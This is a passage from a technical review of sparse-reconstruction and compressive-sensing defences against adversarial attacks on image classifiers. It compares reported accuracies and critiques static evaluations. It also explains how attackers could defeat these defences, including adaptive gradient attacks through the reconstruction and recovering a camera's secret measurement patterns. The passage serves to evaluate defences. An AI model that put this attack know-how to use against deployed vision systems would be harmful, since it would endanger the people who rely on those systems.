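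Even if a better proof improved the constant, a method that returns every sparse image unchanged could not remove a perturbation that turns one sparse image into another, as with the brightened grey picture in the previous section.

Methods that alter sparse images slightly, such as soft thresholding, face the same limit. Take two sparse images $x_1$ and $x_2$ at distance $2\varepsilon$ from each other, and suppose the defender receives the picture halfway between them. It could be either image after a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$, and any reconstruction lies at least $\varepsilon$ away from one of the two. For $\varepsilon=1$, the grey pictures $(2,2,2,2)$ and $(3,3,3,3)$ are such a pair, with $(2.5,2.5,2.5,2.5)$ halfway between them. So no reconstruction method can guarantee an $\ell_2$ error below $\varepsilon$ for every sparse image, and leaving the picture unchanged already guarantees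 an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The same argument works for $\ell_\infty$ budgets. It also partly answers the question that Peck and Goossens leave open, because a bound that covers every sparse image cannot bring $\kappa$ below 1, however good its constants.

The few-pixel theorem avoids the problem because an attacker who may change only a few pixels cannot turn one sparse image into another. Two images with $k$ nonzero coefficients each differ in at most $2k$ coefficients, and by the uncertainty principle such a difference cannot be confined to $t$ pixels when $2ckt<n$. The attacker can reach another sparse image if allowed to change every pixel slightly.

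These guarantees concern distances between pictures, but a classifier does not respond to distance alone. A change of length 1 may flip the label in one direction and leave it unchanged in another. A picture recovered to within a small distance of the original may therefore still be misclassified, and Bafna and colleagues concede that adversarial examples may remain within the radius that their theorem guarantees. They propose starting the algorithm from random values, so that an attacker cannot predict which picture in that radius it will return, but they did not use this in their experiments. In the reviews of the paper published by NIPS (2018), one reviewer objected that approximate recovery of the large coefficients does not by itself protect the classifier, and that an attacker who knew the method might still succeed.

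Conversely, a reconstruction can help without reducing the worst-case distance if it removes the changes to which the classifier is most sensitive. The analysis by Marzi and colleagues captures this effect because it follows the perturbation through to the output. It can therefore show a benefit under $\ell_\infty$ attacks where the distance bounds cannot, but only by assuming random weights.

For the same reason, a loose bound does not show that a defence fails. Suppose the attacker adds $(0.5,-0.5,0.5,-0.5)$ to the grey picture. This is a fine ripple with the same $\ell_2$ length of 1 as the darkening that basis pursuit doubled. Basis pursuit removes part of the ripple and returns a picture 0.71 from the original, while hard thresholding with $k=1$ removes all of it. The theorem's bound is 6 in every case. Whether the perturbations that fool a trained network are more like the ripple or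 the darkening depends on the network and on what the attacker knows, and recovery theorems account for neither.

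## Experiments with attacks that ignore the defence

Between 2018 and 2021, four groups tested whether sparse reconstruction protects trained networks from perturbations that would otherwise fool them, and reported large gains in accuracy. All their attacks were static, meaning that the groups computed the perturbations without accounting for the reconstruction. They then reconstructed the perturbed images and counted how many were labelled correctly. Most of the attacks used the weights of the classifier alone.

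### Correcting a few changed pixels

Bafna and colleagues tested their hard-thresholding algorithm on MNIST, a set of 28×28 pictures of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Their classifier was a small network with two convolutional layers. They trained it only on pictures reduced to their 40 (MNIST) or 35 (Fashion-MNIST) largest cosine coefficients.

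They used two attacks with $\ell_0$ budgets. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses the network's derivatives to find the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong label, and changes those. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest set of pixels that fools the network. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Attack | Pixels changed | No attack | Under attack | After reconstruction |
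|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | JSMA | 10 | 98.7 | 83.9 | 95.3 |
| MNIST | JSMA | 30 | 98.7 | 41.0 | 86.1 |
| MNIST | JSMA | 55 | 98.7 | 31.1 | 77.7 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | as few as needed | 99.0 | 0.0 | 72.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | JSMA | 30 | 88.5 | 24.8 | 83.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | JSMA | 55 | 88.5 | 16.5 | 80.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | as few as needed | 87.8 | 0.0 | 85.7 |

The algorithm performed far better than its theorem guarantees. Dhaliwal and Hambrook, who saw the same in their own tests, suggest that the restricted isometry property may hold for most sparse vectors even where it fails for some. If so, corruption that is random or chosen without regard to the reconstruction will rarely defeat it, but an attacker who knows about the reconstruction can look for the vectors where the property fails.

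The test also favoured the defender. JSMA is a fairly weak attack. It left 31% of the digits correctly classified after changing 55 pixels, while the Carlini–Wagner attack left under 1% after changing an average of 15 in Dhaliwal and Hambrook's tests. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, Bafna and colleagues told their algorithm how many pixels the attacker had changed in each picture, which a real defender would not know.

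Bafna and colleagues also tested the adversarial patch, a round image that makes classifiers label a photograph "toaster" wherever it is pasted. The patch is about 80 pixels wide in a 224×224 photograph, more corruption than the algorithm tolerates. They therefore changed the algorithm to treat each block of the picture in turn as the corrupted part, and to keep the reconstruction whose remaining picture was sparsest. On 700 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes, the patch cut the accuracy of a pre-trained ResNet-50 from 76.4% to 12.0%. The reconstruction raised accuracy to 59.7% and reduced the share of pictures with "toaster" as the top label from 85.7% to 4.7%.

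Dhaliwal and Hambrook repeated the pixel attacks on 1,000 test pictures per dataset and added CIFAR-10, which has 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. They trained their networks on both the original and the reduced pictures. Hard thresholding and basis pursuit gave quite different results:

| Dataset | Attack | Mean pixels changed | No attack | Under attack | Hard thresholding | Basis pursuit |
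|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 18 | 84.9 | 8.7 | 83.0 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 34 | 84.9 | 2.7 | 63.2 | 67.3 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 15 | 98.8 | 0.9 | 84.2 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | JSMA | 17 | 98.8 | 56.5 | 90.1 | 67.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 91.8 | 5.3 | 84.1 | 71.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | JSMA | 17 | 91.8 | 62.6 | 83.3 | 72.0 |

They designed one further test to meet the theorem's condition. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs to 125×125 pixels, let the attacker change a single pixel, and recovered 275 coefficients in each colour channel. These numbers satisfy the condition for a one-dimensional cosine transform, where $c=2$, but not for a two-dimensional one. The one-pixel attack, which needs the network's output probabilities but not its weights, reduced accuracy from 77.4% to zero, and hard thresholding restored it to 71.8%.

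### Small changes to every pixel

Dhaliwal and Hambrook used two $\ell_2$ attacks, DeepFool and a second version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks they used the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed budget. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.015 is about 4/255. They reconstructed the images with basis pursuit for the $\ell_2$ attacks and the Dantzig selector for the $\ell_\infty$ attacks. DeepFool's results were within two points of Carlini–Wagner's.

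| Dataset | Attack | Mean size | No attack | Under attack | After reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, $\ell_2$ | 0.12 | 84.9 | 8.7 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.015 | 84.9 | 7.4 | 49.4 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, $\ell_2$ | 1.35 | 99.2 | 0.9 | 92.4 |
| MNIST | BIM, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.15 | 99.2 | 4.9 | 74.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, $\ell_2$ | 0.61 | 90.3 | 5.4 | 78.3 |
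| Fashion-MNIST | BIM, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.15 | 90.3 | 5.3 | 57.5 |

Reconstruction helped much less against BIM. Dhaliwal and Hambrook expected this, because small changes to every pixel can add up to a perturbation with a large $\ell_2$ norm. When each attack stops probably matters too. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation leaves the image just across the classifier's boundary, where almost any further processing may push it back, whereas BIM keeps going after the label has changed. High accuracy against minimal perturbations in a static test is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

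Dhaliwal and Hambrook also gave a reason to expect the recovery step to be hard to attack. Basis pursuit with a noise limit is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem, and the Dantzig selector is a linear program. To defeat either, the attacker needs a perturbation that remains after the optimisation, and constructing one "appears non-trivial". For hard thresholding, they repeated Bafna and colleagues' suggestion of random starting values. They reported no attempt at such an attack. The argument is also weaker than it looks in the $\ell_2$ case, because basis pursuit with the full transform matrix amounts to soft thresholding, so the attacker can replace the optimisation problem with a simple formula that has a derivative almost everywhere.

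### Choosing a recovery algorithm by exponential weights

Dhaliwal and Hambrook's defence requires the defender to know which norm limits the attacker, because each norm calls for a different algorithm. Gupta and colleagues tried to remove this requirement with an exponential-weights rule, a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options of unknown quality. One of the rule's four options is CoSaMP, a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks promising coefficients, fits them to the picture by least squares and keeps the $k$ largest. The other three are basis pursuit with different noise limits, one intended for $\ell_0$ attacks, one for $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacks, and one for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

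In each round the defender draws option $i$ with probability

$$p_i=(1-\gamma)\,\frac{e^{\sigma S_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{\sigma S_j}}+\frac{\gamma}{4},$$

where $S_i$ is the option's score so far, and $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ are settings. The term $\gamma/4$ keeps every option in play. The defender runs the chosen algorithm and subtracts the reconstruction from the received picture. The remainder should have a certain form if the option suits the attack. For CoSaMP, it should be small, which suggests that there is no attack. For the $\ell_0$ option, it should be large but concentrated in few entries. If the remainder passes the check, $S_i$ rises by $\lambda/p_i$; otherwise it falls by $1/(1-p_i)$.

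With the published settings for MNIST ($\gamma=0.07$, $\sigma=1.01$, $\lambda=1.25$), all four options start at probability 0.25. If the first option drawn passes its check, it scores $1.25/0.25=5$ and its probability rises to 0.93. The search stops once a probability exceeds 0.8, so a single passed check can end it. If the option fails, its probability drops to 0.09. On CIFAR-10, $\gamma$ is 0.45 and no probability can exceed $0.55+0.1125\approx0.66$, so the search ends only when the remainder becomes small or the rounds run out.

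Gupta and colleagues call their attacks white-box, but the attacks were static and only the defence was adaptive. They generated perturbed pictures with Foolbox, a software library of attacks, and measured the network's accuracy on them "without any reconstruction". They then applied the defence to the same pictures. The MNIST classifier was a small convolutional network and the CIFAR-10 classifier a 32-layer ResNet, both trained on reduced pictures. The budgets were 0.3 and 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and 20 and 35 pixels for JSMA. The tests used 1,000 MNIST and 250 CIFAR-10 pictures per attack.

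| Attack | MNIST, under attack | MNIST, after reconstruction | CIFAR-10, under attack | CIFAR-10, after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.45 | – | 84.41 |
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 1.2 | 93.9 | 0.0 | 75.33 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.0 | 99.75 | 0.0 | 76.0 |
| BIM | 0.0 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 78.66 |
| Carlini–Wagner, $\ell_2$ | 1.5 | 86.46 | 0.45 | 75.53 |
| JSMA | 0.0 | 94.9 | 12.4 | 71.6 |

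On MNIST, the defence did better against projected gradient descent than against the weaker one-step attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* treats such a reversal as a possible sign of gradient masking. Here the more likely cause is that many gradient steps fit the perturbation closely to the undefended network, so it transfers poorly to the defended one. The 99.75% accuracy is also higher than the accuracy without any attack. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same pictures, because an attacker who took the defence into account could always leave a picture unchanged.

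Gupta and colleagues argue that their defence does not mask gradients. On 15 pictures per dataset, they compared the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, under the one-step and the iterative attack. The loss was lower under the iterative attack, which they took as confirmation that this attack is stronger. But both attacks are designed to raise the loss, so a lower loss suggests that the iterative attack is weaker. They also observed that perturbations of unlimited size always succeed. Neither check tests the gradients through the reconstruction, because they used Foolbox to attack the network without the reconstruction step.

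Gupta and colleagues' comparison with Dhaliwal and Hambrook also needs care, because the results come from different networks and budgets. They report 55.9% for the earlier defence against JSMA on MNIST, but in Dhaliwal and Hambrook's results that figure is for basis pursuit against the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the best result against JSMA is 90.1%. Gupta and colleagues also did not test low-frequency perturbations, although they had criticised earlier defences for being weak against them. Their reason was that images in these datasets are too small to have a varied frequency spectrum.

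### A learned encoder and decoder

*ComDefend* consists of two trained networks with nine convolutional layers each. The first, the encoder, turns the picture into a code, and the second turns the code back into a picture. A colour pixel normally takes 24 bits, eight for each of three channels. The encoder produces twelve numbers per pixel, and rounding each to 0 or 1 leaves twelve bits. The code has four times as many numbers as the picture, so the compression comes entirely from the rounding. This differs considerably from compressive sensing in the strict sense.

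Without noise during training, the encoder would store detail in intermediate values such as 0.4 and 0.6, which the rounding destroys. The designers therefore add strong Gaussian noise to the code before a sigmoid function maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The noise hides small differences, so the encoder learns to use values near 0 or 1. The training objective combines the squared reconstruction error with a small penalty on the size of the code. The designers trained both networks on 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures and needed no adversarial examples.

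They then put the pair in front of ordinary classifiers. These are the accuracies at a nominal budget of 8/255:

| Dataset and classifier | Defence | No attack | One-step | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | none | 92 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ComDefend | 91 | 84 | 41 | 88 | 87 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-50 | none | 93 | 38 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
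| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-50 | ComDefend | 93 | 89 | 70 | 90 | 88 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | none | 76 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | ComDefend | 67 | 56 | 12 | 53 | 54 |

BIM again did the most damage. For a comparison with a rival denoiser on ImageNet, the designers lowered BIM's perturbation budget to 3/255 and 5/255. They argued that stronger perturbations need no defence because people can see them, but this holds only if someone looks at the images.

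*Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy* (2022) retested ComDefend on ImageNet, using a ResNet-152 network and images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Under projected gradient descent with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, accuracy was 44%, 32%, 7% and 2% with ComDefend, and 59%, 64%, 50% and 37% with ordinary JPEG compression.

### The cost in clean accuracy

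A defender who cannot tell which images an attacker has altered must reconstruct all of them, so the effect on unaltered images matters as much as the improvement on altered ones. The four studies differ in how fully they report the effect on unaltered images.

Bafna and colleagues report that training on reduced pictures lowers accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on MNIST and less than 2.5 on Fashion-MNIST. Their reconstruction causes no further loss on clean pictures when the algorithm is set for zero changed pixels. They do not report results for clean pictures when it is set for 30 changed pixels, or when the patch version removes a block from a photograph that has no patch.

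Dhaliwal and Hambrook measure their networks' accuracy on original pictures without the recovery step, so that step's effect on accuracy for those pictures is unknown. In the one-pixel test, accuracy after reconstruction was 5.6 points below the original level, but part of that gap may be damage left by the attack. Gupta and colleagues report accuracies of 98.45% on MNIST and 84.41% on CIFAR-10, but give no figure for the same networks trained normally. It is also unclear whether they reconstructed the clean pictures.

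ComDefend reports the most complete figures. The defence lowered accuracy by one point on CIFAR-10 and not at all on Fashion-MNIST, and retraining the classifier on reconstructed pictures eliminated the CIFAR-10 loss. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 9 points for ResNet-101 and by between 9 and 14 for three networks of the Inception family. Losing detail evidently reduces accuracy less for small pictures in ten classes than for photographs in a thousand classes, so the small losses in the other studies may not carry over to realistic pictures.

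### What a static test can establish

A classifier $f$ with reconstruction $R$ is robust on an image $x$ only if $f(R(x+e))$ is correct for every perturbation $e$ within the budget. A static test checks a single $e$ per image, chosen to fool $f$ alone, so the accuracy it measures is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

A four-pixel example shows how a defence can stop an attack that ignores it but fail against another attack of the same size. The picture is the grey $(2,2,2,2)$, and the reconstruction keeps only the largest cosine coefficient. The classifier computes the score $3x_1-2x_2+3x_3-2x_4$ and outputs "cat" if it exceeds 3.5. The clean picture scores 4. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5 and ignores the reconstruction submits $(1.5,\,2.5,\,1.5,\,2.5)$, which lowers the bare classifier's score to −1. The reconstruction turns this back into $(2,2,2,2)$ and the score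 returns to 4, so the defence passes the static test completely. But if the attacker darkens every pixel by 0.5 instead, the reconstruction leaves $(1.5,\,1.5,\,1.5,\,1.5)$ unchanged, and the classifier gives the wrong answer because the score is only 3.

One of the NIPS reviewers had already warned in 2018 that an informed attacker might still succeed. The reviewer said a new attack might exploit the large artefacts in the repaired patch photographs, and still held this view after Bafna and colleagues replied. Another reviewer noted that the algorithm always returns the same output for the same input, and asked whether someone could design a picture that the algorithm would "repair" into the patched one.

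*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* later judged the original test insufficient and added an argument that needs no new attack. Earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels of an MNIST digit can make people read a different digit, so any defence is unlikely to keep more than 75% accuracy when the attacker may change 55. The 77.7% in Bafna and colleagues' results is therefore a better measure of JSMA's performance than of the most damage an attacker could do by changing 55 pixels.

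Static tests are still useful for estimating protection against an attacker who is unaware of the defence, or who made the perturbation before the defence was in place, as with a printed patch already in circulation. They can also show that a defence is weak. If accuracy falls to 12% under an attack that ignores the reconstruction, a better-informed attacker is unlikely to do worse.

Adding more static attacks helps little if they all use the gradients of the same undefended network. Gupta and colleagues left out black-box attacks, reasoning that an attacker with less information is generally less effective. But gradient masking may stop an attacker who follows gradients without stopping one who only queries the system or trains a substitute on its answers, as Mahmood, Gurevin, van Dijk and colleagues (2020) explain in *Beware the Black-Box*. They tested nine defences, including ComDefend,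 with such black-box attacks, and seven improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* estimates that almost no new defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. *Keep It Real* (2025), which examines learned compression as a defence, uses four adaptive attacks in addition to direct gradient descent through the compression model. Static tests are still used, however. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) criticises an earlier study for leaving its defence out of the attack. It calls this unrealistic and contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system must remain secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

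## Optical experiments and secret measurement patterns

Attackers can copy a defence that runs in software and compute their perturbations through it. An optical version moves the measurement into the camera, which records the scene through patterns the attacker does not know. Its designers claim that this prevents adaptive attacks altogether.

### How a single-pixel camera works

The mirror camera described earlier is a single-pixel camera. It filters light from the scene through a sequence of patterns before a single sensor measures it. In *Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast Digital Light Projector*, Kanwal, Johnstone and colleagues (2026) instead project the patterns onto the object. In both cases the sensor records one number per pattern, the total light that reaches it.

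Kanwal and colleagues use Hadamard patterns, which consist of the values +1 and −1 and are orthogonal to one another. Because a projector cannot emit negative light, they show each pattern in two parts, first lighting the +1 positions and then the −1 positions, and subtract the second reading from the first. For a scene with four pixels $(5,1,5,1)$ and the pattern $(1,-1,1,-1)$, the two readings are 10 and 2, so the measurement is 8. The pattern $(1,1,1,1)$ gives 12, and the remaining two patterns give 0. With $M$ patterns $P_m$ and measurements $S_m$, the image is

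$$I=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}S_mP_m,$$

which here returns $(5,1,5,1)$. The formula is exact only for a complete set of patterns. A camera that uses fewer needs a sparse recovery algorithm to get a good image.

A network can also classify the readings without first computing an image. Kanwal and colleagues displayed 144 patterns of 12×12 pixels at 330,000 frames per second and classified over 90% of handwritten digits correctly, at about 1,200 digits per second. They built this system for speed, but one version of the defence has the same structure.

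### The experiments by Kravets, Javidi and Stern

Kravets, Javidi and Stern (2021), in *Compressive imaging for defending deep neural networks from adversarial attacks*, proposed the single-pixel camera as a defence. They reported computer simulations and optical experiments in which a network classified objects in adversarial images captured by the camera. Stern and Javidi describe the set-up in their chapter of a later survey (Javidi, Carnicer and colleagues, *Roadmap on Optics and Photonics for Security and Encryption*, 2025). The camera used a scrambled Hadamard transform, in which a random rearrangement makes the regular patterns behave more like random ones. It took one reading for every 20 pixels, or about 2,500 readings for what would be a 224×224 picture. An algorithm then reconstructed the image, and a ResNet-101 network classified it.

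In the optical experiments, the perturbation was on the object, so it passed through the measurement with the rest of the scene. In a simulation, the perturbation is in a digital file from which the computer calculates the readings. The camera can only protect against perturbations present before the measurement, so an attacker who alters the reconstructed image on its way to the classifier bypasses it.

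The chapter describes the defence against physical attacks as effective but gives no accuracies. It says that optical compressive sensing may not outperform software defences but delivers competitive results. It does not compare the camera with an ordinary one whose pictures are blurred or shrunk to a similar level of detail, which would show whether the patterns do anything to protect the classifier beyond removing fine detail.

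The same group applied the idea to three-dimensional data. In *Defending deep neural networks from adversarial attacks on three-dimensional images*, Kravets, Javidi and Stern (2021) claim that compressive sensing both protects the classifier and encrypts the 3D image. The 2025 chapter reports a simulation on point clouds, the lists of positions that laser scanners produce. The defence stopped 89% of targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks on PointNet++, a point-cloud classifier. The chapter calls these attacks adaptive but does not specify what the attacker knew. The 89% is also not the classifier's accuracy, because a targeted attack fails whenever the network gives any label other than the one the attacker wanted, even a wrong one.

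Optical hardware offers no protection by itself. In *Adversarial attacks on an optical neural network* (Jiao, 2022), a network that computes with light misclassified most of the attack images, which looked very similar to the originals. Any protection must therefore come from the measurement and reconstruction, or from the secrecy of the patterns.

### What secrecy hides from an attacker

*Optical firewall for defending deep neural networks from adversarial attacks* (2021) describes the approach as encrypted optical acquisition. The 2025 chapter treats the scene as the plaintext, the readings as the ciphertext, and the measurement matrix $\Phi$ as a key shared by the camera and the reconstruction algorithm. According to Javidi and colleagues, an adversary without $\Phi$ "cannot develop an adaptive attack".

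A secret key is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle if the system stays secure when the attacker knows everything else, which here includes the sparsity basis, the recovery algorithm and the classifier. But the analogy with encryption is imperfect, because encryption protects a message from someone who intercepts it, whereas here the attacker writes part of the message and wants the defender to decrypt it correctly.

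Whichever patterns the camera uses, its reconstruction must resemble the scene to be useful. A perturbation that any accurate sparse recovery preserves, like the brightening of the grey picture, therefore works even if the attacker does not know the key. More generally, an attacker can draw random patterns, simulate the camera, and look for a perturbation that works on average over many draws.

Secrecy has more effect if the network classifies the readings directly. Suppose a linear classifier computes the score $v^{\top}y$ from the readings $y=\Phi x$. In terms of the scene, its weights are

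$$w=\Phi^{\top}v.$$

In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, an attacker who knows the signs of $w$ can shift the score by 100, while an attacker who guesses them at random typically shifts it by about 1. A real attacker can probably do better than guess, because a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs must respond to features of cats and dogs whatever the measurement patterns are. A model trained on ordinary photographs may respond to some of the same features.

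### An attacker who sees the readings

Because the measurement is linear, anyone who can choose scenes and see the resulting readings can calculate the key. The attacker shows $N$ linearly independent scenes, writes them as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the readings as the columns of $Y$, and solves

$$Y=\Phi X,\qquad \Phi=YX^{-1}.$$

The simplest way to recover $\Phi$ is to light one pixel at a time, since the readings for each pixel are one column of $\Phi$. A huge number of possible keys makes guessing infeasible but does not prevent this calculation.

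Javidi and colleagues acknowledge the weakness but argue that exploiting it takes enormous effort, because the attacker must produce exact physical scenes, place them in front of the camera and record the output $N$ times. The effort depends on the equipment. For a 224×224 picture, $N$ is 50,176. Kanwal and colleagues put the speed of mirror arrays at about 10,000 patterns per second, so 2,509 measurements with two patterns each take about half a second for each scene. An attacker with an aligned screen in front of such a camera could show all the scenes in about seven hours.

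The attack is faster if the attacker knows that the entries of $\Phi$ are +1 or −1. If the attacker lights three pixels with brightness 1, 2 and 4, each measurement is $\pm1\pm2\pm4$. Each of the eight combinations of signs gives a different total, so one scene reveals three columns of $\Phi$. With eight brightness levels, from 1 to 128, and a sufficiently precise sensor, the attacker needs 6,272 scenes, which take less than an hour to measure.

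An attacker who sees the readings but cannot choose the scenes has a harder task. Ordinary scenes resemble one another, so small errors in the readings can ruin the solution. Javidi and colleagues consider the system fairly secure in this case. Another chapter of their survey describes a related failure in a device that proved its identity by how it scattered light. Machine-learning algorithms broke the first integrated version, whose scattering was linear.

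Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign will rarely have access to the readings of a passing car's camera. But if a manufacturer uses the same patterns in every camera, the attacker can buy a camera and measure its patterns.

### An attacker who sees only labels

The attacker needs to know only how the label depends on the scene, not $\Phi$ itself, for which labels give no linear equations. In the linear example, $\Phi$ has $MN$ entries but $w$ has only $N$. If the system reveals its score, $N$ independent scenes determine $w$. If it reveals only the label, the attacker can start from a scene near the boundary between two classes and find how far each pixel must change to flip the label. For a neural network, the same procedure estimates the gradient near one scene.

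These queries are difficult to make on a physical system because each one requires a new scene in front of the camera, and noise can change the answer. The attacker can avoid most of this difficulty by training a substitute model on ordinary photographs, perhaps after passing them through a simulated camera, and computing the perturbation on that model. If the defender uses a public classifier such as ResNet-101 after the reconstruction, the attacker can download a similar one.

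Javidi and colleagues argue that a system that classifies readings directly "conceals the gradients from an adversary" and so makes efficient attacks extremely difficult, if not impossible. But hiding the gradients is a form of gradient masking, which may not stop black-box attacks like those Mahmood and colleagues used against software defences.

### What happens if the patterns leak

*Evaluating Compressive Sensing on the Security of Computer Vision Systems* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared an attacker who lacks the compressive sensing model with one who has it. The 2025 chapter cites this study in support of secrecy. The 2024 study used digital models and no camera. CSNet learns both its measurements and its reconstruction. ISTA-Net uses a classical measurement matrix and a trained network that imitates iterative thresholding. SDA, an autoencoder, compresses by keeping the largest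 value in each small neighbourhood, which is not a linear measurement. CSNet and ISTA-Net kept one measurement for every ten pixels, and SDA kept one value for every nine.

Cheng and colleagues used targeted projected gradient descent with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.005 and 0.05. The following figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures, which they had enlarged and converted to greyscale. They show the change in the attack's success rate, in percentage points, compared with the same classifier without compressive sensing:

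| Model | Budget | Attacker lacks the model | Attacker has the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSNet | 0.005 | −75.1 | −33.5 |
| CSNet | 0.05 | −84.5 | −1.1 |
| SDA | 0.005 | −54.8 | −40.8 |
| SDA | 0.05 | −7.2 | −1.8 |
| ISTA-Net | 0.005 | −76.3 | +19.9 |
| ISTA-Net | 0.05 | −93.6 | +0.1 |

At the larger budget, a leak removed nearly all the protection. At the smaller budget, CSNet and SDA still helped, but ISTA-Net made the system easier to attack than the bare classifier. Cheng and colleagues found that all three models enlarged the perturbations, with an increase 1.5 to 2 times greater for ISTA-Net than for the others. An attacker who has the model can use this amplification.

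The results are weaker evidence about secrecy than the comparison suggests. Cheng and colleagues call the attack without the model "black-box", but they computed it on the bare classifier, so it was static. Their attacker made no queries and trained no substitute model. They therefore did not test the most important case for a secret key, an attacker who knows everything about the design except the matrix. Like the point-cloud figure, these success rates include only cases where the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen label.

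The SDA results also show that secrecy is not enough when the reconstruction preserves the perturbation. At the larger budget, the attack still succeeded when the attacker had no information about the model. Hiding the model reduced the attack's success by only 7.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by less than 0.1 points on chest X-rays with the same type of classifier.

A defender who gets the compressive sensing model from a supplier must also trust the supplier. Cheng and colleagues retrained the models so that an unchanged classifier would label pictures from one class as another. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this raised the rate of that specific error by 43.5 percentage points for CSNet and 8.2 for ISTA-Net, averaged over three pairs of classes. On the X-rays, the increases were 78.7 and 59.1 points.

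### Changing the patterns for each image

As a countermeasure, Javidi and colleagues suggest changing the key periodically. Changing it for every image would prevent an attacker who sees the readings from combining equations across images, because each image would give only $M$ equations for the $MN$ entries of its own matrix. However, if software generates the patterns from a short secret number, the attacker may be able to recover that number instead.

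New patterns would also make queries less reliable, because the same scene could receive different labels. The attacker would have to repeat queries and look for a perturbation that works for most patterns. A single leaked matrix would help the attacker little, but they could still simulate the camera with randomly drawn patterns.

An iterative recovery algorithm can use a different measurement matrix each time, as long as the camera and the algorithm stay synchronised. A network that classifies readings directly is trained on readings from one matrix, so changing the matrix requires retraining the network or using one designed to handle many matrices. Javidi and colleagues name fast optical systems with changing matrices as future work.

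## How an attacker takes the reconstruction into account

An adaptive attacker looks for a perturbation that fools the whole system. Let $f$ be the classifier, $R$ the reconstruction and $L$ the classifier's loss. The attacker tries to make

$$L\big(f(R(x+e))\big)$$

as large as possible while keeping $e$ within the budget. Each step of projected gradient descent needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the incoming pixels. By the chain rule, that gradient is $J^{\top}g$. Here $g$ is the gradient with respect to the reconstructed picture, and the matrix $J$ records how each reconstructed pixel responds to each incoming one. Standard software supplies $g$ for any neural network. The difficulty lies in $J$, because the reconstruction may be long, random or not differentiable.

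### A projection that keeps a quarter of the coefficients

Suppose the defender represents the image in an orthonormal basis, keeps a fixed quarter of the coefficients and sets the rest to zero. This reconstruction is a linear projection $P$, so its Jacobian is $J=P$. If there are four coefficients and the defender keeps only the first, the perturbation $(1,1,1,1)$ becomes $(1,0,0,0)$, and its $\ell_2$ norm falls from 2 to 1. The perturbation $(2,0,0,0)$ also has norm 2, but the reconstruction leaves it unchanged because it lies in the kept subspace.

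Suppose a linear classifier with weights $(1,1,1,1)$ follows the projection. Without the defence, the best perturbation of norm 2 is $(1,1,1,1)$, which shifts the score by 4. With the defence, that perturbation shifts the score by 1, but $(2,0,0,0)$ shifts it by 2. The defence therefore removes half of the attack's effect, although a static test, which reuses the first perturbation, would show a reduction of three quarters. If the defender keeps a fraction $q$ of the coefficients and the weights are spread evenly, the fraction of the original effect that remains is $q$ in a static test and $\sqrt{q}$ in an adaptive one.

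The attacker finds $(2,0,0,0)$ without any special insight. The gradient through the projection is $Pg=(1,0,0,0)$, so every step already points into the kept subspace.

### Random masks and expectation over transformation

A defender can instead draw a new mask for each picture, keeping each coefficient with probability 1/4. The attacker then has no subspace that always survives the mask. A perturbation keeps a quarter of its energy on average, whether it is concentrated in one coefficient or spread over thousands. The concentrated perturbation passes whole a quarter of the time and is otherwise removed, while the spread one loses about three quarters of its energy every time.

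But the mask removes the same share of the picture as of the perturbation. If the defender multiplies the surviving coefficients by 4 to keep a linear classifier's score correct on average, the perturbation's average effect also returns to full size. Only the sparse recovery step can treat the two differently, by filling in the picture's missing coefficients but not the perturbation's.

Peck and Goossens use much milder masks, which keep between 76% and 92% of the Fourier coefficients, depending on the classifier. A perturbation spread evenly over the coefficients retains 87% to 96% of its $\ell_2$ norm after such a mask, so the soft thresholding must account for most of the defence's effect.

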